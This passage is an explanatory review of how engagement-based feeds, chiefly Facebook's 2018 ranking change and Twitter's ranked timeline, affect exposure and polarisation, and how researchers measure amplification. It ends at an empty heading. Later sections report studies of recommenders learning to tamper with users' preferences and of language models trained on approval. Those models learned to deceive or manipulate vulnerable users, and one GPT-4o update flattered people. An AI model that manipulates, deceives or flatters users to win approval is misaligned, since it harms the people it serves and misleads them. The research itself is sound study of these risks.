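After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while remaining just as active. Merrill and Oremus do not report how large the reductions were. Around the same time, Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes. The change to the angry reaction may therefore not account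 for the whole effect. The result is still important because employees had feared that less provocation would mean less engagement.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for giving the impression that Facebook had singled out anger for extra weight, when Facebook had weighted all five new reactions equally. The numbers support this criticism. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the "angry" clicks would have been worth 2.1 billion points and the "love" clicks 55 billion, so Facebook mainly boosted posts that people loved. However, angry reactions were concentrated on a small set of posts, where the extra points could matter a lot.

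### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Employees later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its role in ranking civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change for both subjects in spring 2020. These tests are the most direct evidence in the documents that the 2018 objective did harm, because false content spread less when Facebook changed part of the ranking. They do not show how much angrier the ranking had made people or politics.

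The change depended on software that could recognise a civic post. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, employees warned that the software missed many such posts in the countries where they most feared violence. They planned a month-long experiment on 4% of users in most of these countries, with one percentage point as a comparison group and three divided among three measures:

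- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares;
- showing fewer posts that were two or more reshares away from the original;
- removing the downstream prediction of shares for all content, whatever its subject.

The employees preferred these measures because they didn't require anyone to judge individual posts, which made the measures easier to defend. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content.

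In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts and a few countries. She told colleagues afterwards in writing that Zuckerberg didn't think they could "go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Stepanov's account of the meeting doesn't establish that Zuckerberg was indifferent to falsehood, but it does show that he wanted to protect MSI itself, even from a fix for the side effects of a measure Facebook had introduced two years earlier to stand for something good.

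Facebook held back other fixes for political reasons. Republican leaders had met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the ranking change. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, regarded the change as a way to suppress conservative videos. According to an internal post from August 2019 reported by Gizmodo, Facebook abandoned an update meant to favour high-quality news because it wanted to avoid accusations from "some quarters".

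Some existing protections also failed because the scores used to rank posts had no upper limit. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. Most posts scored a few hundred, so this normally pushed them far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered the missing limit and found that a few scores reached a billion, which was high enough to put a post at the top even after the score was halved.

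In August 2021, a month before the *Journal* published its report, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In a fuller statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, 2021), the company said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that the change had served its stated aim, since research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than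 the alternative. A spokeswoman argued that Facebook could not be the main cause of polarisation, because polarisation was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular.

The historical point is correct, and it is a good answer to those who blame the 2018 change for political division in general. But Facebook's data scientists claimed only that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for outrage. Campaign posts can still get nastier in an already bitterly divided country when nasty posts reach more people. On well-being, the finding that users valued posts from close connections supports the company's emphasis on friends, but not its choice to give a comment 30 points.

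### Local parties in the United States

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of more than a thousand local parties, most at county level. For years, Republican and Democratic posts had received similar numbers of comments, shares and reactions. The researchers used a changepoint model, which estimates when the pattern in a data series changes, and found a break near the end of 2018. From then on, Republican posts received far more interactions than Democratic posts, even though the Democratic parties posted more often.

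In an interview for *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022), the researchers said how many times people shared each side's posts.

| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

The same parties' posts on Twitter showed no such jump, as Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reported. This makes it less likely that Republicans had become more interested in politics everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a change in how they used Facebook in particular.

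The timing makes it hard to blame the January announcement for the break. Facebook launched MSI at the start of 2018, but Democratic posts still got more shares than Republican ones over the next six months. A later adjustment to the ranking may have caused the break, or users and parties may have taken time to adapt. The researchers wrote that it "seems possible" that changes in ranking were responsible, and Reuning said that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

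Meta called the finding "implausible". It said that MSI had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The American midterm elections took place that November, but an election alone would not easily explain why the gap was still there the following spring. The reduction in public content doesn't rule out the finding either, since a ranking can show fewer public posts overall while giving one kind of page a larger share of them.

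### News outlets after the change

A study using Meta's own data comes closer to isolating the effect of the change. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* compared how often American users shared articles from 35 news outlets before and after January 2018. Shares of the less reliable outlets rose by roughly a fifth, and shares of the more reliable ones fell by about as much. The two groups had followed parallel trends until the update, and visits to the outlets' websites and Google searches for them did not diverge in the same way.

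Three of the least reliable outlets lost shares, probably because Facebook introduced a separate update against untrusted sources at the same time. Shaw took most of the reliability scores from a survey of Americans' attitudes to the outlets, so the scores measure reputation more than accuracy. Shaw also found that people became more likely to share news that suited their politics, even after accounting for what they had seen. Shaw's explanation is that the closeness multipliers sent people's posts to more like-minded friends, who were less likely to correct them. That may be right, but Facebook introduced the multipliers together with the new points for comments and reshares, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

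Germano and colleagues tested their model of ranking on the same event. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who used Facebook or formed their opinions online with people who did not, before and after 2018. The first group became more extreme in its views and more hostile across political lines. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other events that year may have affected the groups differently.

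If the 2018 points had taught publishers to provoke, they should have become less provocative when Facebook reduced the reward. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven large American newspapers and found that the online headlines were more partisan and more negative. After Facebook announced on 19 July 2022 that it had put less emphasis on comments and shares for political content, the online headlines moved closer to the print ones in partisan slant. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking changes what professionals write, because the print headline shows how the same newspaper presented the story to readers outside the feed.

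The negative tone of the headlines, however, did not change. Editors may have had other reasons for gloomy headlines, such as attracting clicks from search engines. They may also have responded to Facebook's declining importance rather than to its new weights. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), a study of nearly 7.9 billion reactions to news posts, found that news became less visible during these years, which would have made writing headlines for Facebook less worthwhile.

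### What the points left out

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's original survey appeared quite limited. The documents mention questions about who interacted with whom and how, but none about what people's posts or comments said. Someone who told Facebook that comments from friends were meaningful was probably thinking of kind ones, but under the points system, a few sentences of abuse about a cousin's politics could earn the same 30 points as a few sentences of sympathy after a death.

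The emoji reactions were just as ambiguous. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although Facebook would then show them similar posts more often. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, while Facebook counted it the same as "love". Facebook had chosen its target partly for users' well-being, but the target still rewarded provocation because it counted reactions regardless of why people reacted.

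## Whether the system also changes its users

Facebook's 2018 points changed which posts people saw, and probably what some publishers and parties wrote. They may also have changed what readers want.

It is difficult to tell whether a recommender system changes its users, because a feed can become narrower or more extreme while their tastes stay the same. The system may learn what a person likes and leave out everything else. Popular posts may also rise in the ranking and become more popular because they rose. But a system that plans ahead could steer its users, raising its future score by changing them so that they are easier to predict or engage.

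### Narrow feeds and unchanged tastes

Suppose someone clicks on 12% of the football posts they see and 10% of the cooking posts. A system that ranks purely by predicted clicks will fill the feed with football, and the person's history will soon look like that of someone interested only in football. If they then come to like cooking more, the system will not detect the change, because it has stopped showing them cooking posts. Rules that add variety, like those in X's code, reduce the problem.

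A platform's audience can also change even if no individual user does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which makes its average reader more extreme. To show that individuals' tastes have changed, a researcher would have to offer the same people the same choice before and after they used the feed.

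### How popularity feeds on itself

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a popularity loop in which likes and shares crowd out accurate news. Each person in the model has an estimate of some fact, such as how much good a vaccine does, and most of these estimates are close to the truth. Articles also report estimates, but before clicking, people can see only which side an article is on. After reading it, they may like or share it if its estimate is close to their own.

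The formula makes people with more extreme views more willing to like or share. In its simplest version, nobody exactly at the centre is willing to, compared with 39% of people one standard deviation away and 86% of people two standard deviations away. Germano and colleagues compared simulations in which the ranking counted only clicks with simulations in which each like or share added the equivalent of 100 clicks. With the extra weight, the average distance between the truth and what people read rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the measure of polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8.

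If everyone is equally willing to react, the effect reverses. Most people are near the truth, so their likes lift accurate articles, and a higher weight then reduces both misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues think this version may apply to entertainment and sport. They cite Facebook data in which people towards the political extremes did much of the sharing of political news, but not of lighter news. The same weight could therefore be harmful for political news but helpful for lighter news in the same feed.

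Personalisation in the model makes each side's ranking depend mainly on its own side's clicks. People then read more from their own side, and polarisation rises. Misinformation hardly changes, because people replace their opponents' errors with similar errors from their own side.

Germano and Gómez then helped test the idea on real people. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans to read news about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants saw ten headlines about a single event, each labelled by political leaning. They chose one article and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

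In the first stage, 432 people saw the headlines in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so an article at the top was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the same article at the bottom. People favoured articles that matched their own views. About half of those at either political extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. These results supported the model's main assumptions.

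In the second stage, 1,534 people used rankings that changed with each participant's choices. One version showed everyone the same list and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users, and added 100 points for each like or share. Each version ran three times per topic, for a total of 24 runs with about 253 participants each. The table shows the articles' average final positions, with 1 at the top.

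| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left-leaning users' list | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centrist users' list | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right-leaning users' list | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the second version, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist users' choices did not change significantly. Consumption became more extreme on all four topics, though the change was not significant for climate change. It also became more polarised on every topic except gender policies.

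Participants chose only one article per topic, so the list had no time to change their tastes. They clicked on more extreme articles because earlier participants had pushed those articles to the top. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the popularity loop, but it provides little evidence about whether feeds change people.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the second version mattered, because D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the reward for likes together. Only their simulations separate the two, and in those personalisation did more to increase polarisation. Making a like worth 100 clicks is an extreme setting, and participants could not scroll past the news to look at something else. The tests may also overstate statistical significance, because they treat each click as independent although earlier clicks in a run influenced later ones.

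Another experiment did measure beliefs. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), nearly 500 people first reacted to posts making short arguments on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then read feeds that the researchers had assembled from these posts using different ranking rules, and stated their beliefs before and after. Readers found high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but the posts tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. The effects varied considerably between topics. The comparison suggests that a ranking can affect what people think as well as what they click on, but it does not show how long the new beliefs last.

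### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a much stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm told to maximise clicks learns to make people's preferences more predictable, rather than simply showing them what they already like, because it can then choose items they are likely to click on. In his account, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

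Russell thinks a recommender system can change its users without being very intelligent. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that these algorithms are not "particularly intelligent", yet have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users to make them more predictable, but doubts that this is already happening. It argues that making people more predictable is difficult, and that any gain might be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. It adds that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can lead to many more clicks without changing what the person wants.

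The claim also depends on which clicks the system is optimised for. A system optimised only for a click on the next post has no incentive to change a user, because the change would affect only later clicks. It may still change people by accident. Russell's argument requires that the system, or the company's method of choosing systems, also count later clicks.

### A two-post example

Suppose a system will show a user two posts. The user has a 30% chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 20% chance of clicking on a piece of political outrage. Seeing the outrage first makes the user keener on it, so the chance of a click on a second such post is 50%. (These numbers are invented as well.)

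| First post | Expected clicks on the first post | Best second post | Expected clicks on the second post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.30 | Gardening | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Outrage | 0.20 | Outrage | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A system that maximises immediate clicks starts with gardening, which yields 0.30 expected clicks to outrage's 0.20. If it maximises total clicks instead, it starts with outrage, because the 0.10 lost at first is outweighed by the 0.20 gained later. It needs only records in which this order led to more clicks, not a concept of outrage or of changing anyone's mind.

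The advantage depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose outrage makes only some users keener, and the system can detect afterwards which ones. Over two posts, starting with outrage is worthwhile only if it works on more than half of users. Over ten posts, that threshold falls to about one in eighteen.

Planning ahead isn't always bad for users. If the first post were an introduction to chess instead of political outrage, many people would be grateful for a new hobby, but a system that counts only clicks would treat the two cases alike. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable, in addition to any measurement of whether a feed changes people.

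### Simulated systems that learned to steer

Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender built to predict clicks accurately can improve its predictions or make its audience easier to predict. Their main finding is that a system may start changing its audience in this way even though nobody has changed its objective.

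Researchers tested this with a simple game. In each round, a learning algorithm chooses between two actions, one of which earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. An algorithm that maximises only its current score should always take the half point, and ordinary ones almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of these algorithms learned to give up points now for the sake of later rounds. Each copy was still trained to maximise only its current score, but the selection method favoured copies whose choices happened to raise their later scores.

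The same selection method made a simulated news recommender more accurate, and it also made its users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in similar ones. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

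The finding matters for real feeds because companies use A/B tests to choose between rankings. The tests could favour a ranking that makes people more dependent on the feed, even if it is optimised only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and it would happen only if the effect on users appeared before the A/B test ended.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommender systems designed to plan ahead. These use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. They define user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to increase their long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence opinions and would get more reward by doing so. The system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ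 from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

In some research, exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. To find out whether a recommender system would exploit this effect, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user was recommended 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for either of the other types. Based on the research, each article from the opposing side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

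The system recorded only which sources it had recommended and which recommendations led to clicks. With a left-wing user, it identified the user's leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session, then in the second quarter recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the remaining half, it recommended left-wing articles to the user, who was now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the rule did not affect, it recommended centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with users not included in training.

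A much simpler strategy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm repeatedly learned to polarise people although a harmless alternative was almost as good. But the similar rewards also mean the algorithm gained little from tampering, even in a simulation designed to make tampering possible. On a real platform, with noisy data and thousands of topics, a learning algorithm might never detect such a small advantage.

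### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check a recommender for this problem before a company launches it. Russell was one of the paper's authors. The method has four steps:

- train a model on past records to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences will change;
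- simulate how the preferences would develop under the new recommender;
- compare the result with changes that seem safe;
- train the recommender again with a penalty for departing from them.

"Safe" is difficult to define. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, the preferences people started with and those they would develop if they saw randomly chosen items. Neither is ideal, because people should be free to change their minds and a random feed is an odd standard for what is natural. The researchers therefore treat a large departure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

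Researchers tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences the feed makes easy to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the users' choices over a session, measured by three standards.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By original preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
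| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' preferences so far that their original selves would have found its recommendations worthless. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, though less far, so removing the ability to plan did not eliminate the shift.

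The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. When they trained the recommender on a learned model of users, as a real company would have to, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48.

These numbers don't measure how strong steering is on any actual platform, because the researchers deliberately created a setting that rewarded changing people's preferences. They also write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", a considerably more cautious position than the one in *Human Compatible*.

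### Do real feeds plan ahead?

Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere where reinforcement learning led to significant gains in real use. Facebook tested it for choosing which notifications to send, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Facebook's paper doesn't show whether a short-sighted method would have done just as well.

X's published formula, by contrast, adds up predictions about how a user will react to a single post. It therefore mostly captures short-term effects, although X can still choose the formula's weights based on their longer-term effects.

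Public sources do not show how many of today's feeds plan over long periods, or how far ahead they look. A company's use of reinforcement learning would not by itself prove that its feed manipulates anyone. The system may have learned, for instance, that people come back more often if it doesn't keep showing them the same joke. A system that plans over one evening would have much less opportunity to change someone's politics than one that plans over a year. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what reward the system receives and over what period, and to compare users' preferences before and after they use it.

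### Did YouTube radicalise people?

The best evidence about real users concerns YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube's recommendations always seemed to lead to something more extreme. If they did, any of the three loops could be responsible.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) appeared to support the claim. The researchers analysed more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and found that many people who commented on white nationalist videos had earlier commented only on milder channels. This showed that people's viewing had shifted, but not that recommendations were the cause. When the researchers followed YouTube's recommendations without a viewing history, they could easily get from the mildest group of channels to an intermediate one, but they reached the most extreme group only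 through recommended channels, not recommended videos. Real users have viewing histories, so they may have seen different recommendations.

Muhammad Haroon and colleagues later gave 100,000 automated accounts a viewing history with a political leaning. YouTube recommended videos that matched that leaning. The share from conspiratorial and other problematic channels grew as the accounts followed more recommendations, especially for accounts on the far right, but it never exceeded about 2.5%. The study is evidence that recommendations narrow what a viewer sees and shift it somewhat toward problematic channels, for a viewer who always clicks on the next suggestion.

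Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the actual browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no sign that YouTube's recommendations were driving people to far-right videos. Most of that period came before YouTube announced, in January 2019, that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. Viewers often arrived from other websites, and what they watched on YouTube resembled what they read elsewhere. In a study of 1,181 people in 2020, Annie Chen and colleagues found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe.

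Observing viewers does not show what they would have watched without the recommendations. In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore used what they called counterfactual bots. The bots first watched the same videos as a real user. Some then continued with the videos the user chose, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the users had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan content. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan leaning after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer to adjust.

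None of these studies measured whether recommendations change opinions, but Naijia Liu and colleagues did in 2025, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and made its recommendations either balanced or slanted, including some that imitated a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. Even strong changes to the recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarise people.

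That seems fair for typical viewers over short periods. The experiments could not detect very small effects, or effects that build up over months. An average over thousands of people could also hide a strong effect on a few, and radicalisation is rare enough that a few people might matter a great deal. But those who still think YouTube's recommendations radicalise people have to explain why most people who watch extremist videos already held extreme views.

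### Chatbots that learn from users' approval

Companies also train chatbots on people's reactions, which creates a similar incentive. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when it optimises for approval from simulated users. The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them, for example by encouraging a harmful habit when the user wanted to hear it defended. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so average results would have hidden the problem. Filtering the training data with another model helped in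 some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

OpenAI encountered a milder problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in small A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The model had learned to exploit a taste for praise that users already had, so the episode doesn't show that the model changed them.

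A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues later that year came closer to showing such a change. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore make it more flattering.

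## How amplification is measured

Researchers usually express amplification as a ratio:

amplification ratio = exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline

Exposure may mean the number of people who see a post, the number of times it appears on a screen, or its share of the feed. A ratio of 1 means both feeds give the post equal exposure. Many researchers subtract 1 and report a percentage, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes 50% and a ratio of 0.4 becomes −60%.

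Suppose a football club posts a video of the goal that won a cup final, and the video gets far more likes than most posts. The table shows how many users would see it in three different feeds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feed | Users who see the video, per 1,000 | Engagement-based ranking compared with this feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking | 60 | – |
| Chronological feed | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, or +50% |
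| Most popular posts first | 150 | 60 ÷ 150 = 0.4, or −60% |

The chronological feed shows the video only to followers who look soon after the club posts it. The engagement-based ranking also shows it to football fans who don't follow the club. The popularity ranking puts it near the top of everyone's feed, including those of people who hate football. The engagement-based ranking therefore amplifies the video compared with the chronological feed and suppresses it compared with the popularity ranking.

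*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses what users had already chosen, rather than a feed, as the baseline for measuring amplification. In its film data, a list of the most popular films amplified films with content warnings, such as those for blood and gore, more than the other methods did. A personalised recommender suggested fewer such films than users' own histories contained.

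In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that a useful measure should specify the content, the baseline and the period it covers. They prefer to count how often people see a post rather than how often they like it, since users have little control over what a feed shows them. They also want the measure to hold users' behaviour constant, which is much harder because people behave differently when their feed changes.

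### Why no baseline is neutral

Most studies use a chronological feed as the baseline, even though it favours accounts that post often. If a user follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and a friend who posts once, the newspaper accounts for 50 of every 51 posts in the feed. A ranking that gives the friend a larger share will appear to suppress the newspaper, although one could equally say that the chronological feed amplified it.

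Chronological feeds also have no defence against spam. Dean Eckles, an MIT professor who had worked at Facebook and was then a consultant to Twitter, told a US Senate subcommittee about a leaked Facebook test. He said that people whom Facebook moved to a chronological feed saw far more content that was probably bad, such as spam, and hid many more posts (Eckles, 2021, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*).

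On some platforms, it is unclear what a chronological feed would contain. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, point out that someone designing one for Facebook would have to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts on which a friend has commented. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new upload would be useless.

A deeper problem is that a chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which the platform has influenced by showing them accounts through its ranking, search function or "who to follow" box. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich use a simulation to show how much this can matter.

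Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts whose interests were all drawn from the same distribution. In each round, every account posted a number representing its current interest. The ranking showed each user the posts closest to their own number, but it also boosted a few favoured accounts regardless of relevance. Users then had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured how much exposure the favoured accounts got compared with a chronological feed.

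When the ranking had been equally biased throughout, the measured amplification was zero, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had gained so many extra followers that the chronological feed favoured them just as much. If the earlier rounds had been fair, the same measurement would have shown that a large boost gave these accounts about four times the exposure. When the ranking had been strongly biased earlier but was only slightly biased now, the favoured accounts appeared to be at a disadvantage.

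Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the simulation cannot measure the size of this error on an actual platform. It still shows that a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of fairness on a platform that has ranked posts for years.

People also change whom they follow when their feed changes. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts about fishing and politics, and whose politics the user dislikes. The ranking hides most of the political posts, which looks like a filter bubble compared with a chronological feed. But a user who saw all of them might unfollow the relative, and would then see even fewer opposing views than with the ranked feed.

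Lum and Lazovich suggest avoiding the baseline where possible. If a post is plainly harmful, a platform can count how many people see it. To find out whether a platform treats groups unfairly, researchers can measure how unequally it distributes exposure and how satisfied readers are. Someone must still decide how much inequality is too much.

### Political parties on Twitter

The largest published measurement of amplification comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). The study compared a random 1% of accounts, which Twitter had kept on a chronological feed from 2016, with another 4% that had the ranked feed. The chronological group had 11,617,373 accounts and the ranked group had 46,470,596, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Many of these accounts were dormant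 or bots, and fewer than 2 million of the chronological accounts were active on a given day.

The researchers found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. For each day between 1 April and 15 August 2020, they counted the users in each group who had seen at least one tweet from a given party. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

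The ranked feed amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

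The chronological group saw far fewer posts a day than the ranked group, so its members had fewer chances to see a tweet from any party. The gains for every party therefore do not show that politics took up a larger share of the ranked feed. Comparing the parties' gains is more informative, because the larger number of posts gave every party the same advantage.

Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what many critics expected. Neither governing nor opposition parties had a consistent advantage.

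Huszár and colleagues got a different result when they measured politicians individually. Some politicians' reach rose by as much as 400% and others' fell, but a politician's amplification had no statistically significant association with their party. The two results are compatible because the audiences of politicians in the same party overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in a group with the chronological feed and 200 in an equally large group with the ranked feed, an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians share the same 100 readers in the chronological feed but have separate readers in the ranked one, the party's reach goes from 100 to 400, a gain of 300%. If the second party's politicians have separate readers in the chronological feed but share the same 200 in the ranked one, the party's reach stays at 200.

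A headline saying that Twitter amplified the right is therefore true of parties but not of the average politician. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the concern is how many voters a party reaches or whether individual politicians are treated unfairly. The party figure is more relevant to the first concern, and the figure for individual politicians to the second.

The researchers also examined about 100 million tweets that linked to news articles, and the results depended partly on which company's media bias ratings they used. Under AllSides' ratings, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the partisan left had relatively low amplification and most other groups differed little.

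### Why the cause remained unknown

Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right gained more, because their experiment compared two whole feeds that differed in several ways. The ranked feed ordered tweets using predicted likes, replies and retweets, and also added tweets from outside a user's network, often because someone the user followed had liked them. A party whose supporters press "like" more often could gain from these additions even if the ranking model treated all parties the same.

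The researchers also suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. If right-wing parties wrote more tweets that people reply to, a ranking with no information about party would still spread their tweets further. Twitter said that explaining the pattern was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" than finding it, because the pattern resulted from interactions between people and the platform. The holdout group had every part of the ranking removed at once. To separate the possible explanations, Twitter could have varied the parts one at a time, for example by removing only the reply prediction for some users.

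Twitter had used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking changed during the experiment, partly as a result of it. People in the ranked group could switch to the newest tweets, but the researchers still counted them as having the ranked feed. The chronological group still got personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. The study therefore measures the effect of offering people Twitter's ranked home feed in mid-2020, rather than of ranking for engagement in general.

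### Feeds that researchers built on Bluesky

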